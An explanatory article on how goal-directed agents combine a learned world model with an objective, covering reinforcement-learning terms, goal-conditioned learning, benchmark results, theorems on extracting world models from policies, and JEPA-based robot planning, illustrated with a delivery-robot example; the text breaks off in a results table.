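# How goal-directed agents combine a predictive model with an internal objective

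## An agent's predictive model and its objective

A goal-directed agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Examples include animals, chess programs, warehouse robots and software agents that carry out tasks on people's computers. Many such agents use a predictive model, also called a world model, to estimate what will follow from each available action, and an objective to rank those outcomes from better to worse. Most of the vocabulary for describing how the two combine comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

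In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions there before taking them. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) suggests Craik's passage as the possible origin of today's work on world models.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose a delivery robot is in room A with a parcel for room B, and a door joins the two rooms. The short route goes through the door and past an open stairwell, where the robot could fall. The long route follows a corridor well away from the stairs. The robot should reach room B, and it should not fall.

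A state, $s$, describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is, whether a door is open and how much charge the battery has. An action, $a$, is something the agent can do in that state, such as rolling forward. Time advances in steps, so $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Designers decide what the state includes, and they usually leave a lot out. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes agents that work in two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). The state in these simulations is what appears in the agent's prompt, including the task, a step counter and the five most recent observations and actions. The simulator also keeps an internal state that no model receives.

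The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the robot rolls forward beside the stairwell, it might enter room B with probability 0.95 and fall down the stairs with probability 0.05. The standard framework, the Markov decision process, assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

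A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$, and it can be a lookup table or a large neural network.

After each step the agent receives a reward, $r$, which is a single number. Suppose the robot gets 10 for arriving in room B, −100 for falling and 0 for everything else, and that the trip ends on arrival or on a fall. The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

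$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, arriving on the second step is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start of the trip, and arriving on the fifth is worth about 6.6, so earlier arrival is better. When $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

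The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. A state's value can differ sharply from its reward. The spot beside the stairwell gives a reward of zero, but for a robot about to roll forward its value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

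In most current papers, "critic" means a learned value function, which predicts the return. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, instead uses "critic" for the component that supplies the reward and "adaptive critic" for the one that learns to predict the return.

### Why neither part selects an action alone

A world model is a learned stand-in for the transition probabilities. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, define it by a formula that, in the symbols used above, comes to

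$$p_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters and $o'$ for what the agent observes next. A robot whose camera shows only part of the building cannot read the state off directly. Its model has to infer a latent state, a compressed internal description, from the history of observations and actions.

The action on the right of the bar matters most. *World Model for Robot Learning*, another survey from 2026, does not count systems that only generate plausible video as world models. A realistic video of a robot moving down a hallway is little help in choosing between the door and the corridor unless the video changes correctly with the action.

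The formula also contains a reward, $r$. Zidan and colleagues note that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often define a world model as a transition function together with a reward predictor, which is convenient because one network can output both. But a reward predictor has learned something about which outcomes count as good, and that information belongs to the objective. Without the reward term, the formula describes a world model in the strict sense, a predictor of what happens next.

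An agent's objective is whatever it uses to rank outcomes, such as a reward function, a cost, a goal state or a set of preferences. Reinforcement learning usually assumes the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected cumulative reward. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal more generally, as a preference ordering over distributions over experiences. Given any two distributions, the agent either prefers one or treats them as equivalent. In the paper's example, a rat in a maze prefers paths likely to reach food when it is hungry and paths likely to reach water when it is thirsty. Its choice of path can change while its knowledge of the maze stays the same.

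The delivery robot allows a small calculation. Its world model predicts that the short route takes two steps with a 5% chance of a fall on the second, and that the long route takes five steps with no such risk. Those facts do not settle where to go, since a robot built to test its own crash sensors would head for the stairs. The rewards of 10 and −100 do not settle it either, because they contain no information about which movements lead to room B. The two parts meet in the action value:

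$$q_\pi(s, a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s, a, s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

The model supplies $p$ and the objective supplies $r$. The value function $v_\pi$ depends on both, since it sums the rewards the agent can expect. With the figures above, the short route is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 and the long route about 6.56, so the robot should take the corridor. Changing either the model or the objective alone can reverse this decision. Without the penalty for falling, the short route is worth 8.55 and becomes the better choice. If the penalty stays but the predicted chance of a fall drops to 1%, the short route is worth 8.01 and is again the better choice.

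Current systems for language agents do something similar with learned components. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, the agent proposes several candidate actions. When at least two differ, the world model predicts the next observation for each, and a critic estimates how good the resulting state would be. If the model predicts that the episode will end, the score comes from the predicted outcome instead of the critic. While the system collects these scores, the agent still carries out its first candidate, regardless of how the others score. Scores therefore affect the agent's actions only if it also has a rule for choosing based on them, the simplest being to take the action with the highest score.

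Some agents use neither a predictive model nor an objective when choosing an action. A model-free system can learn a policy from rewarded trial and error alone, then run that policy. The objective shapes the policy during training and so still influences how the agent acts afterwards.

An agent's predictive model and its objective may not separate cleanly. Amir and colleagues connect the usual division between describing the world and evaluating it with David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", and they doubt that the division holds for minds. They argue that what an agent represents depends on its goals. Someone crossing a busy road needs to track the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to track which vehicles are free. Likewise, the robot's state description must include the stairwell if its objective concerns falling. But this argument is about how a state description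 is chosen. Once a designer or a learning process has chosen one, predicting the next state and ranking it are still different calculations, and either can be wrong when the other is right.

### Names for the part that holds the objective

Some writers use "intent layer", which is not a standard term, for the part of an agent that holds the objective and scores predicted outcomes by it. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the reward function, while economists and decision theorists use the term utility function. The computer scientist Yann LeCun includes a "cost module" in his proposed architecture for autonomous machines. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, "prior preferences" serve the same purpose. Keller and colleagues use an "intrinsic drive module" that scores the transitions their world model predicts.

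The word "intent" is ambiguous because neighbouring fields already use it for other things. In intent-based networking, an operator declares a result in business language and the system works out the technical policies. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) extends this to whole information systems. Its example is an instruction to keep a payment service available during a promotion. The upper layers turn the instruction into service commitments and plans, while another layer keeps checking the logs for compliance. Intent in this sense is a person's declaration. *The Universal Intent Layer*, a proposal on a company's website, comes closest in wording but describes a stored record of goals, sub-goals, success criteria and constraints that travels through the stages of an AI pipeline. Such a record could supply an objective, but keeping a record is different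 from scoring predicted outcomes.

An older usage of "intention" comes from the belief–desire–intention model, which is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) equates desires with goals and constraints, and intentions with the plans an agent has adopted. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) likewise defines intentions as the subset of desires to which the agent has committed. The delivery robot believes that the door is open, desires to deliver the parcel and stay upright, and intends to go by the corridor. If someone blocks the corridor with a ladder, the robot should drop that intention and keep both desires. An "intent layer" therefore holds what this tradition calls desires, and its name suggests the wrong component to readers who know the tradition.

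### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Writers also call an agent's objective "intrinsic" in at least three senses: the agent stores the objective inside itself, computes it from its own knowledge, or pursues it for its own sake.

Whether an objective is stored inside an agent depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that all reward signals arise inside the agent. Even the reward from food depends partly on how full the animal is. Barto adds that "reinforcement learning agent" properly refers to the learning component within an animal or robot, so the rest of the body counts as part of its environment. The delivery robot's battery gauge is inside the chassis but outside the learning component, so whether a charging goal is "internal" depends on which boundary one means.

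Researchers who build curious machines usually focus on the agent's own knowledge. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan write, "Intrinsic is not a synonym of internal." A child who works hard on homework to get a dream job later has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the work serves a separate end. For machines, they propose a stricter test, taken from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as a prediction and an observation, regardless of what the information is about. A drive to find surprising situations is intrinsic by this test. A drive to find food or water is extrinsic, even though it arises inside the animal, because it depends on what particular signals mean for the body.

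We can apply the test to the robot by replacing its battery gauge with a thermometer. A reward for surprise works as before, but a reward for high readings now keeps the robot warm instead of charged. Curiosity, which rewards things like prediction error, passes the test, and so does empowerment, which rewards having many distinguishable outcomes within reach.

Barto and colleagues argue against a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. In their evolutionary account, both exist because they helped animals reproduce, and they differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour does so. Eating, for example, helps sooner and more obviously than play. This is a good reason to expect hard cases in animals, but a weaker reason to doubt the classification of a machine's reward function, since an engineer can inspect the formula and see whether it refers to anything in particular.

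Philosophers call a goal final if an agent pursues it for itself, and instrumental if the agent pursues it because it helps with another goal. The psychology of motivation began with a similar idea. Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, report that the term "intrinsic motivation" first appeared in work on rhesus monkeys that kept at mechanical puzzles for long periods without any outside reward. The dominant theory of the time, which held that animals act to correct physiological imbalances, could not explain this behavior. Oudeyer and Kaplan give a simpler human example of a child who loves tennis and dislikes cycling but will still cycle to the court.

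In the philosophical sense, hunger can count as intrinsic motivation. An agent whose objective rewards only eating pursues food for its own sake, even though a curiosity researcher would call the reward extrinsic. Three goals that the delivery robot might have show how much the senses differ.

| Goal | Stored inside the agent? | Computed from its own knowledge? | Pursued for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
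| Stay charged | Yes, if the charging rule runs on board | No, because it depends on what the battery reading means | Only if the objective rewards charge itself; a robot that charges in order to deliver has an instrumental goal |
| Seek surprise | Yes, if the robot compares predictions with observations on board | Yes | Only if surprise itself earns reward; a robot that explores to speed up later deliveries has an instrumental goal |
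| Reach room B | Yes, once the dispatcher's order is in its memory; no, if a remote server keeps the goal and sends only movement commands | No, because it refers to a particular place | Yes, if arrival earns the reward; no, if room B is only on the way to the charger |

The right-hand column has no fixed answers because a goal's wording does not determine whether it is final. That depends on what else the agent pursues and whether it would still pursue the goal if doing so no longer served its other goals. For example, a robot that charges only so it can make deliveries has no reason to look for a socket once the deliveries end, but a robot whose objective includes staying charged will keep looking for one.

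## Policies that take the goal as an input

The delivery robot's reward function is specific to room B. If the next parcel has to go to the kitchen, an engineer must write a new reward function and the robot must learn a new policy. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning avoids this by making the goal an input to the policy. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. A dispatcher can then redirect the robot by changing $g$, without retraining it.

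The value functions also take the goal as an input. $v_\pi(s, g)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent pursues $g$, and $q_\pi(s, a, g)$ is the expected return if it starts with action $a$. For a robot just outside the kitchen, the value is high for the goal "kitchen" and lower for "room B". The idea goes back at least to Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning to achieve goals* (1993). *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) credits Schaul and colleagues (2015) with the framework for learning policies that an agent can reuse across goals.

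Designers still have to decide what can count as a goal. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) allows any complete state to be a goal, which requires no knowledge of the task. For the delivery robot, though, a complete state would include the battery level and the position of every door, when the dispatcher cares only about the room. Designers can instead define goals by a few coordinates, but then they have to choose which ones.

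*Enhancing autonomy and efficiency in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* (Yang, 2025) divides the rest of the work into selecting a goal, learning to reach it, and exploring further after arrival. An agent that resets on reaching the edge of familiar territory never explores beyond it, and Yang's agents did better when they kept exploring from there.

### Reward on arrival

The usual reward is 1 on arrival at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Because of discounting, the best policy reaches the goal quickly. But this reward doesn't penalize falling, so the delivery robot prefers the short route past the stairwell. A requirement that must hold for the whole trip, such as not falling, has to be handled separately.

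Learning from a reward that comes only on arrival is slow. Suppose an untrained robot picks at random among four moves at each step, and only one sequence of five moves leads to room B. It will succeed on about one trip in a thousand, or one in a million if the route takes ten moves. Every other trip returns zero reward, whether the robot stopped one step short or never left room A. One remedy is to explore inside a learned world model instead of the building, as Duan, Mao and Zhu do in *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation*. A simpler remedy is to make better use of the failed trips.

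### Hindsight relabelling

Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed hindsight relabelling in 2017. Suppose the robot sets out for room B, takes a wrong turn and ends up in the kitchen. It has failed to reach its goal, but it has correctly demonstrated how to get to the kitchen. The robot therefore stores the trip twice, once with the original goal and once with "kitchen" as the goal.

| Step | What happened | Reward if the goal is room B | Reward if the goal is the kitchen |
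|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left room A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Entered the corridor | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Turned left at the junction | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Entered the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

With $\gamma$ still at 0.9, the robot can learn from the last column that when the kitchen is the goal, the final move has a value of 1, the move before it 0.9, and the first move about 0.73. It can also relabel the trip with the junction as the goal, since it passed through there.

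The relabelled record is valid because the transition probabilities do not depend on the goal. Turning left at the junction leads towards the kitchen wherever the robot meant to go. However, the learning method must be able to use actions that the robot chose while pursuing a different goal.

Relabelling helps the robot reach room B indirectly, because one network handles all the goals and the way to the kitchen shares its first two steps with the way to room B. A robot that can reliably reach the junction is much more likely to find room B by chance from there than one that wanders at random from room A. If no trip ever comes near room B, relabelling can't help the robot reach it.

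### Contrastive methods

Contrastive methods estimate how likely the agent is to reach a state, without a hand-written reward. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) treat the value of an action as a discounted probability of being at the goal. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of being stopped before each step. The value is the probability that the robot is at the goal when it is stopped. If it needs five steps to get there and then stays, that probability is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

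The agent learns this quantity by solving a matching problem. One network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a possible goal. The critic gives the pair a score $f(s, a, g)$, which is higher the closer the two lists are. During training, the critic sees one state $g^{+}$ that the agent really did reach later on the same trip, mixed with states from other trips, and it has to pick out the real one. Its loss is

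$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g^{+})}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. If the robot turned left and later reached the kitchen, and the critic scores the kitchen at 2 and the loading bay at 0, it assigns the kitchen a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. To do well over many trips, the critic has to give high scores to the states that follow an action more often than they turn up in general. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the current goal.

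### How well these agents perform

OGBench is a benchmark for offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets. The tasks include steering simulated bodies through mazes, moving blocks with a robot arm and pressing buttons to solve a puzzle. Each task has five test goals, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

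Park and colleagues tested six methods in 2024. One, imitation, copies the recorded actions that led to a goal. Two others, implicit V-learning and implicit Q-learning, estimate the best value that the recorded data allow. A fourth, the quasimetric method, learns a distance between states that can depend on direction, just as going up a ramp takes more effort than going down. A fifth, the hierarchical method, chooses a nearby subgoal and then the actions to reach it.

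| Task | Imitation | Implicit V | Implicit Q | Quasimetric | Contrastive | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze | 1 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 27 | 46 |
| Four-legged "ant" in a giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Point in a maze with random teleporters | 25 | 45 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Robot arm moving two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
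| Robot arm solving a 3×3 button puzzle | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

No method was best in every test. The quasimetric method did well in an ordinary maze but failed almost completely when some exits were random. Park and colleagues explain that methods which assume a predictable world tend to treat lucky outcomes as the result of good decisions. For example, an agent that uses only the best outcome to evaluate a teleporter will overrate one that sometimes leads to a dead end.

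Methods also often failed to combine short experiences into longer routes. When the data contained only trips of up to four maze cells, so the agent had to combine up to eight of them, the best method with the ant succeeded in 94% of attempts in the medium maze, 67% in the large one and 2% in the giant one.

Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents in the online setting, where agents collect their own experience. Their networks had up to 1,024 layers, while earlier systems typically used two to five. They counted how many of the 1,000 steps in each trial the agent spent near its goal. Going from 4 layers to 64 raised this count from 13 to 649 for a humanoid, from 61 to 441 for an ant in a big maze, and from 308 to 762 for a robot arm pushing an object. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. The humanoid with 4 layers fell over or threw itself at the target, while the one with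 16 layers walked.

Depth alone was not enough. In one experiment, a deep network and a shallow network learned from the same data, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one if the third network was also deep, but both did badly if it was shallow, because the data then covered too little of the environment. On OGBench, where the data are fixed, extra depth helped little or not at all, and performance fell sharply in two of three test environments. Extra depth also slows training, which in a humanoid maze took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

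Newer work has focused on changing how agents represent distance and on breaking long routes into shorter ones. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) lists both among the main families of current offline methods. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) replaces flat geometry with a curved one, in which the available space grows very quickly with distance. Researchers are also still working on random outcomes. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) focuses on the OGBench environments with the most randomness.

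Long routes also remain hard. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (September 2026) compares thirteen methods on OGBench. In the large point maze, the best averaged 71% over the five goals. On one goal in the large humanoid maze, none exceeded 9%. The comparison omits the hierarchical method, which averaged 49% in a large humanoid maze in the 2024 tests, so these results do not represent the best available score.

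### Whether such an agent needs a world model

Most of these agents are model-free, so they never learn to predict the next state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need internal models, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have one. Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out the transition probabilities of its environment from the actions it chooses.

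The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from every state to every other. A robot that can fall down the stairs violates this last condition if the fall breaks it permanently, but not if someone carries it back up. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and that its policy is deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same action given the same inputs.

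In this theorem, a goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, such as "eventually be at the door, then at the next step be in room B". The number of items in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also list alternatives, and satisfying any one of them is enough. The definition does not include "always", so it cannot directly express an instruction such as "never fall".

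A bounded agent is one whose success rate stays close to the best possible. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, its policy must satisfy

$$P(\text{success at } \psi \mid \pi) \;\geq\; (1 - \delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(\text{success at } \psi \mid \pi'),$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bounded agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition sets no conditions on how the agent works or how it learned.

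#### Reading the model off the policy

Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when the robot pushes it, and we can only give the robot goals and watch its first move. We offer it a choice between two goals:

- turn left, then push the door 20 times, with at most $k$ of the pushes opening it
- turn right, then push the door 20 times, with more than $k$ of the pushes opening it.

The turns don't affect the door and only show which alternative the robot is pursuing. Suppose the door opens 30% of the time. With $k = 5$, the chance of at most five openings in 20 pushes is 0.42 and the chance of more than five is 0.58, so a good agent turns right. With $k = 6$, the chances are 0.61 and 0.39, so it turns left. We raise $k$ from zero, see the robot switch at six, and estimate the probability as 6/20, or 0.3. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole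 transition function.

An agent with a positive failure rate may switch a little too early or too late, which is where the error comes from. If $P$ is the true transition probability and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, the theorem guarantees

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105, at goal depth 51, which corresponds to 25 attempts. At depth 201, or 100 attempts, it is at most $\sqrt{0.5/180}$, or about 0.053. Halving this bound takes roughly four times the depth.

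The guarantee is weaker for rare events. At depth 51, the error bound on the robot's 5% chance of falling is 4.6 percentage points, so the recovered estimate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 9.6%. With the original rewards of 10 and −100, the robot should use the corridor only if the chance of a fall is above about 2.5%. If it relied on an estimate at the low end of the range, it would wrongly go past the stairs. At depth 201, the lowest possible estimate is 2.7%, which is just high enough for the robot to choose correctly. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may not need to learn some low-probability transitions.

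#### The experiment and the exceptions

The same paper reports a test in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and a simplified version of the procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from their policies. At goal depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence.

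However, these agents were model-based: each learned an explicit transition model and used it to choose actions. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure works, even on imperfect agents. It provides no evidence that a model-free agent would have acquired the same knowledge.

The theorem also doesn't apply to myopic agents, which optimize only for the next step. If pushing the door is more likely to open it than pulling, a myopic agent should push, whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. It can choose the best action without estimating the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy places no limit on what the probabilities could be.

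An agent with a single objective reveals little more. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one reward function contains $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment, where $n$ is here the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For an environment the size of the experiment's, that is about 46 bits, or less than half a bit for each of the 100 state–action pairs whose outcomes a world model has to predict. An informal account of the result, *how much information does an optimal policy contain about*, explains that the formula holds because the policy specifies one correct action per state and nothing else. The delivery robot with a fixed destination could therefore behave perfectly even though its policy reveals very little about the building.

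Current goal-conditioned agents fall between these cases. They pursue many goals, but each goal is normally to reach a single state eventually, which has depth one. At depth one the error bound is infinite. The result for myopic agents does not apply either, since the goal need not be met at the next step. The agents also have success rates of zero on some OGBench tasks, far below the competence the theorem assumes. There is other evidence that some of them learn about their surroundings. In one of Wang and colleagues' mazes, the four-layer critic rated positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the passage around it.

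#### Knowing the probabilities and planning with them

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses one when it acts. An enormous lookup table with the right first move for every goal would satisfy the definition of a bounded agent, and the same procedure would extract a model from it, even though the table does no planning.

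Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its first move the agent can wander at random and still get back to the door as often as it needs to. Only the first decision requires knowledge, because it depends on whether a low or a high count is more likely. The theorem's test is therefore close to asking the agent for the probability directly. A time limit would force the agent to find efficient routes, but Cifuentes notes that it could also make the result false.

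Cifuentes extends the 2025 proof to partly observed worlds, such as a building that the robot sees through one camera, and to agents that choose actions at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Without that condition, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives and reveal nothing. The extension still defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result fails, because an agent that sees the same thing in every state can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the states. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav show only that the agent learns a model of its observations, and they assume that the environment regularly returns to its starting point.

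### Reading the goal from behaviour

Richens and colleagues recover the model from the policy and the goals. Planning produces a policy from the model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the model.

Suppose we watch the delivery robot take the corridor. If we know its model and that it gets 10 points for arriving, and we assume that it always picks the best route, we can infer that the penalty for falling is more than about 44 points. We can't infer how much more, because the robot would take the corridor whether the penalty was 50 points or 5,000.

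Observing the robot in more environments narrows the range of possible penalties. If we keep lengthening the corridor, a robot with a penalty of 100 will still take it at nine steps but switch to the stairs at ten. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the penalty is between about 94 and 104. Richens and colleagues cite a similar general result, that observers can fully determine a reward function only if they know the best policy in several environments.

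All of this depends on the assumption that the robot chooses well. Without that assumption, the same trips also fit a robot that wants to fall down the stairs but reliably picks the worst route to them, a robot that has no preferences and follows a fixed habit, or a robot that finds each movement rewarding in itself. Lengthening the corridor does not rule out these explanations, because each can be adjusted to match whatever the robot does next.

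Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is general. Any policy is compatible with many pairings of a goal and a way of pursuing it, including pairings with opposite goals. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd pairings are about as simple to describe as the sensible one. An observer who wants to infer the robot's goal therefore needs other grounds for believing that it plans competently, such as knowledge of how its engineers built it.

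## Choosing actions by scoring predicted futures

Some agents with a world model predict and score the results of possible actions each time they act. Others practise inside the model during training and keep the policy they learn. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that either kind of agent can reuse its model for a new task. Only the goal or reward function has to change, because the world still works the same way.

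### Planning at the moment of decision

Suppose the delivery robot has a camera, and the dispatcher sends it a photograph of room B instead of the room's name. An encoder, which is a network that turns images into latent states, converts the robot's current view into $z_t$ and the photograph into $z_g$. The world model then predicts the latent state $\hat z_{t+H}$ that would follow a sequence of $H$ actions, feeding each prediction back in to make the next. The planner looks for the sequence whose predicted end is closest to the goal:

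$$a^{*}_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \big\lVert \hat z_{t+H}(a_{t:t+H-1}) - z_g \big\rVert_1$$

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers, and $H$ is the planning horizon. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for planning, while other systems use squared differences. The goal image and the distance measure make up the objective and are not part of the world model.

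A robot can't check every sequence, especially since real motors accept a continuous range of commands. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method, a way of searching by repeated sampling:

1. Start with a bell curve for each number in the plan, with a mean and a spread.
2. Draw many candidate plans from these curves.
3. Predict where each candidate ends and measure its distance to the goal.
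4. Keep the few candidates with the smallest distances, called the elites.
5. Reset each curve to the mean and spread of the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the final means as the plan.

Suppose the robot is in the corridor near room B. A plan consists of two turns, measured in degrees, each followed by a short drive. Positive numbers are left turns. Both curves start with a mean of 0 and a spread of 40. The robot draws four candidate plans and will keep two.

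| Plan | First turn | Second turn | Predicted end | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | 10 | Against the far wall | 9 |
| B | 20 | 40 | In the doorway of room B | 4 |
| C | 40 | 20 | Just inside room B | 2 |
| D | 60 | −50 | Further down the corridor | 7 |

Plans B and C are the elites. Their first and second turns each average 30 degrees, with a spread of 10. The next four candidates will therefore mostly have turns between 20 and 40 degrees, and some may end closer to the goal than plan C did.

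When the search ends, the robot carries out only the first action or two, takes a new picture and plans again, a method called model-predictive control. Replanning lets the robot correct for a slipped wheel or a door someone has closed. The robot can also start each new search from the unused part of the last plan. Zholus and colleagues use 15 search rounds for the first plan and 10 for each later one.

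The formula scores only the predicted end, so a route along the edge of the stairwell gets the same score as one through the corridor if both end at the same spot. Risk is even easier to miss when the model predicts a single outcome. Zholus and colleagues train their model to minimise absolute error, which favours the median outcome, so a 5% chance of falling might barely affect the prediction. A search through thousands of plans can also find one that scores well only because the model is wrong.

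The latent state has to serve both the model and the objective. If the encoder gave every image the same latent state, the model would predict perfectly and every plan would appear to reach the goal. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, avoid this by training the latent states so that the robot's actions can be inferred from them. They then trained the latent states so that physical measurements such as position and speed can be inferred from them too. This raised planning success from 63% to 85% on a reaching task and from 83% to 98% when pushing a T-shaped block.

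Planning this way takes a lot of computation. The robot experiments in *RoboJEPA* use 4,096 candidates per round and five steps per candidate, so ten rounds require 204,800 predictions. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the state at the end of a whole action sequence directly, which takes one prediction per candidate instead of five. A second network proposes a promising plan from which to start the search. Across four simulated tasks, this planner took 11 milliseconds per plan and succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 730 milliseconds and 82.4% for an earlier planner that predicted step by step.

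### Robots that plan towards a picture

The planners in this section are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict latent states instead of pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an encoder trained on video and a predictor of about 300 million parameters that was then trained on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The recordings had no rewards and no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

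The system then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It moved the arm to a target position in every trial, and it picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that learned by imitation and was also given goal images, moved the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%.

For tasks that involved moving an object, though, the planner had three goal images. The first showed the object in the gripper, the second near its destination and the third in place. The planner pursued them for 4, 10 and 4 steps, so people had already worked out the order of the task. In the timed comparison, it looked only one action ahead. According to *V-JEPA 2*, longer plans are difficult because errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions, and because the number of possible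 action sequences grows exponentially with the plan's length.

#### RoboJEPA

Zholus and colleagues kept the same basic design but used far more data and gave the planner only a picture of the final state. Their training set combines 23 public datasets from 12 robot platforms. It holds 15,022 hours of video covering 6,692 hours of robot activity, because several cameras often filmed the same movements. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, all using the same fixed encoder.

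They tested each predictor on a real arm, with 30 attempts per task. The grasping task required the robot to grip an object, and the lifting task required it to hold the object in the air until the end of the attempt. A pick-and-place attempt succeeded if the object ended up at the target, even if the robot dropped it along the way.

| Parameters | Grasp (%) | Lift (%) | Pick and place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
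| 22 million | 30 | 2 | 17 |
| 50 million | 30 | 8 | 13 |
| 100 million | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 300 million | 37 | 18 | 17 |
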